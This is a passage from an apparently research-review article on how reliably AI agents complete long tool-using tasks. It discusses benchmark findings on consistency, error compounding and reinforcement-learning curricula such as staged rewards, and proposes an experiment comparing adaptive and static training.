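The average fell by 24 points from the shortest tasks to the longest, but not steadily, partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of its horizon. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same duration needs 15 to 25. With partial credit, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups, while the score on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

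Khanal and colleagues also found that models rank differently on capability, measured by success on the shortest tasks, than on reliability, measured by success on the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on the shortest tasks but 20 points apart on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place to fourth, although it had led by only one point on the shortest tasks. The same four models led both rankings, so the short tasks did identify the strongest group. Both rankings use average success, so they show that task length matters but don't measure consistency.

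The variance amplification factor that Khanal and colleagues report has a similar limitation, because its values follow almost entirely from average success. The factor divides the variance of success on tasks over 30 minutes by the variance on shorter ones. Khanal and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of capability, since the four strongest models scored between 2.37 and 2.60 and the other six between 0.26 and 1.26. However, the variance of pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), depends only on the success rate p and is highest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones, which by itself raises the variance by a factor of 2.4 (the reported value is 2.60). Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, which gives 0.31 (reported as 0.26).

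One of the two harnesses let the agent save notes, which then appeared in its prompt on every turn. On tasks over 30 minutes, this memory scaffold lowered the partial-credit score of six models and left four about the same. The clearest losses were 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral Small 3.2. Two of the six losses were only 0.03, a change the paper counts as neutral for another model. Saving notes used some of the agent's limited steps, and rereading them used some of its limited input. The result is therefore evidence against this simple notepad under tight limits, but not against memory in general.

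### Do errors compound?

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. They assume that a long task has four times as many steps as a short one, so independent errors would make the long-task success rate equal to the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B reached 22%, below the 33% this predicts, but eight of the ten models did better than predicted.

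*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly by joining tasks into chains. Its 19 models had to repair and complete jobs that use web services, either as single subtasks or as chains of up to 20. Average success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 61% on chains of 20, or to 74% when chains that no model completed are excluded. For the chains that at least one model completed, multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks predicts only 41%.

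Part of that difference comes from the grading, which checks the final result and only those earlier steps that later ones depend on. The chains also took fewer actions than their length suggests, since the median successful run on a chain of 20 subtasks used 14 tool calls. Results within a chain were probably correlated as well, because a model that can handle the first few subtasks in an environment can usually handle the rest. Neither study supports estimating success on long tasks simply by multiplying success rates on short ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks, so for now developers have to test long tasks directly.

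### How often current models succeed every time

Wan and colleagues ran each model five times on each of their 467 tasks. Across the 19 models, the share of tasks solved at least once ranged only from 85% to 92%, while the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The models therefore differed mostly in consistency. Requiring all five runs to succeed lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 26 points from its average, and the strongest models' scores by 2 to 4 points. Wan and colleagues don't break these figures down by chain length, so the figures don't show whether consistency falls faster than average success as tasks get longer.

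Other agent tests from October 2026 found large gaps between how many tasks agents solved at least once and how many they solved every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents incomplete or ambiguous instructions. When a constraint was ambiguous, a GPT Sol model and GLM-5.3 each solved 49.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 25.5% and 31.3%, respectively, in all three.

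The strongest models are inconsistent even on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%.

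If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have produced 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly, and the other half came from questions it answered correctly only some of the time. The measure therefore combines the faults of the imaginary Agents A and B. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and the models answered in a single turn without tools. The results show that a model with high accuracy can still be inconsistent, but they can't be used to estimate reliability on long agent tasks.

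### TravelPlanner: where staged training helped

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested which training choices help, which measurements of finished models can't show. It changed one choice at a time on TravelPlanner, the trip-planning benchmark on which GenEnv gained only 2.3 points. An agent searches for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes an itinerary. It succeeds only if the itinerary follows every commonsense rule and meets every constraint from the user. Three Qwen2.5 models first learned to imitate 1,198 successful runs, which averaged nine tool calls. They then trained with reinforcement learning on 1,000 generated requests, using GRPO except in the runs that compared algorithms.

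The first experiment compared three fixed rewards with a staged one. The staged reward gave partial credit for individual rules in the first two passes through the data. In the next two passes it gave credit only for satisfying a whole category of rules, and in the last pass only for complete success. These are the success rates on 1,000 test requests:

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
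| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Partial credit throughout | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Credit for whole categories | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Complete success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The staged reward produced the highest score for the two smaller models and the lowest for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance and larger ones do not. However, the leads at 1.5B and 3B are 1.1 and 1.7 points, less than the standard error of about 2 points for a difference between two scores. The 5.8-point deficit at 7B is harder to explain by chance, so the evidence that staging hurt the largest model is stronger than the evidence that it helped the smaller ones. Each score also comes from a single training run.

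The stages followed a fixed schedule, so the 7B model lost its partial credit at the same point in training as the 1.5B model. A schedule that responded to each model's progress might have avoided the loss, but Wu and colleagues did not test one.

The best reward for travel planning was not always the best for other tasks. Wu and colleagues also gave the agents a search tool and tested them on seven sets of factual questions. The staged reward gave the lowest average score of the four rewards at 1.5B parameters (16.9%, against 25.6% for the best) but the highest at 3B (35.0%). At 7B, giving partial credit throughout lowered the average from 41.9% after imitation training to 36.7%, although the same reward had produced the best travel planner.

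### Difficulty, variety and failing tools

To test how the mix of difficulties affects training, Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model on four sets of 1,000 requests, counting requests with more constraints as harder. All four runs used the staged reward and the same number of updates. Training only on hard requests gave a success rate of 25.9%, only on medium ones 41.1%, and only on easy ones 45.3%. A mixture of all three reached 49.9%. The low result for hard requests is consistent with how GRPO works, since rare successes leave few groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. The proportions in the mixture stayed fixed during training, so the experiment supports including easy tasks but does not test whether it helps to adapt the difficulty as the agent improves.

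The number of different requests mattered even more than whether the set was easy or mixed in difficulty. Raising it from 100 to 1,000, with the same mix of difficulty and about the same number of updates, increased success from 37.5% to 49.9%. That 12.4-point gain is larger than the 1.2 to 7.1 points that CoEvolve's adaptation added over static tasks. An adaptive system that keeps writing new tasks could therefore beat a small static set through variety alone. Doubling the number to 2,000 added only 0.9 points on travel planning and lowered the average on factual questions from 35.0% to 32.2%.

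Discarding uniform groups also helped only the smallest model. Wu and colleagues tested this with DAPO, without generating replacements for the discarded groups. The 1.5B model's success rate was 36.9% with DAPO and 30.1% with GRPO, but the 3B and 7B models scored 2.6 and 4.4 points lower with DAPO than with GRPO.

In the last experiment, tools failed at random during the 3B model's training. The model's success in a test without failures changed little when up to 5% of training calls failed, but dropped clearly at 10%. With nine calls per attempt, a 10% failure rate disrupts about 61% of attempts, and a 5% rate about 37%. Because the test had no failures, the experiment doesn't show whether practice with them made the agents better at recovering.

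None of these experiments reports how often an agent completed the same request in every attempt, and none tested the agents on longer trips than those in training.

### Studies that come close

A curriculum can also make no difference. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard training with random-order training on the same budget and found that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning consistently benefited from the easy-to-hard order. The problems were synthetic logic puzzles, so the result may not carry over to agents. It still shows why a curriculum should be compared with the same tasks in random order.

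The best evidence that training can turn occasional success into repeated success comes from imitation learning. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained terminal agents on a teacher's runs, cut off at different lengths, and gave each agent eight attempts per task. The agent trained on the shortest runs solved 24 tasks at least once, but it solved 15 of them in only one or two attempts. Tripling the length mostly increased how often the agent succeeded on tasks it could already solve, and added few isolated successes. This suggests that training on longer runs can improve consistency, although the training data did not adapt to the agent.

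*GRADUS* (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built a curriculum from the rules of a customer-service environment, such as which bookings a customer may cancel. An 8B agent trained on it averaged 76% success, against 59% for the best of three other ways of generating tasks with the same teacher, agent and amount of data. A 30B agent trained on the curriculum averaged 89% on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, almost matching Claude Opus 4.5's 90%. These are averages over five runs, so they don't show how often either agent succeeded every time. *GRADUS* also finished the curriculum before training, so it could not adjust the tasks to the agent's progress.

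*ARISE* (2026) adapts training to the agent's changing weaknesses. In three test runs on 87 tasks, its lowest score was higher than the highest score of any baseline of similar size, so its lead is unlikely to be due to luck in the test. But the comparison uses average pass rates, and the three runs did not repeat the training.

### The missing experiment

A decisive test would start from one checkpoint and train three groups of agents with the same update rule:

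- *Adaptive*: the agent's results determine which tasks come next.
- *Replayed*: a new agent trains on the exact tasks from an adaptive run, in random order.
- *Static*: the same generator writes an equally large and varied set before training, with the same maximum length and no information about the agent.

Comparing the first two groups would show how much it helps to train on each task at the right time, and comparing the last two would show whether adaptation produced better tasks. Most of the studies compare only adaptive and static training, which can't separate these effects. Every group should also use the same total amount of computation, including the computation used to write, check and judge tasks.

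Each method needs several training runs. If scores from runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two methods with one run each has a standard error of 4.2 points, which is larger than many of the gains reported for adaptive training. Five runs per method would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

If the training tasks need up to 20 dependent actions, the test should include tasks that need 20, 40 and 80, and a program should check the results. Each agent should attempt every task eight times, using the same harness and the same reasoning budget as the others, because a larger budget can make a model more consistent without any training. In Kelly and colleagues' test, high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for consistent success from 63.1% to 80.5%. Before seeing any results, the researchers should also decide which checkpoint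 to test.

These invented results for the 80-action tasks show how to interpret the outcome:

| Agent | Average success | Success in all eight attempts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 50% | 30% | Baseline |
| Adaptive, first possibility | 60% | 42% | More capable and more reliable |
| Adaptive, second possibility | 60% | 30% | Higher average only |
| Adaptive, third possibility | 50% | 38% | More reliable at the same average |

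An adaptive agent might outperform others on tasks of 20 actions but not on tasks of 80. That would mean it had become better at tasks of the length it was trained on without learning to work for longer.

Testing would probably cost far less than training. Giving fifteen agents eight attempts at each of 300 tasks would take 36,000 attempts. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per attempt, so at that price the test would cost under $200, although longer tasks would cost more. Researchers who have kept their adaptive and static checkpoints could run the test without new training.
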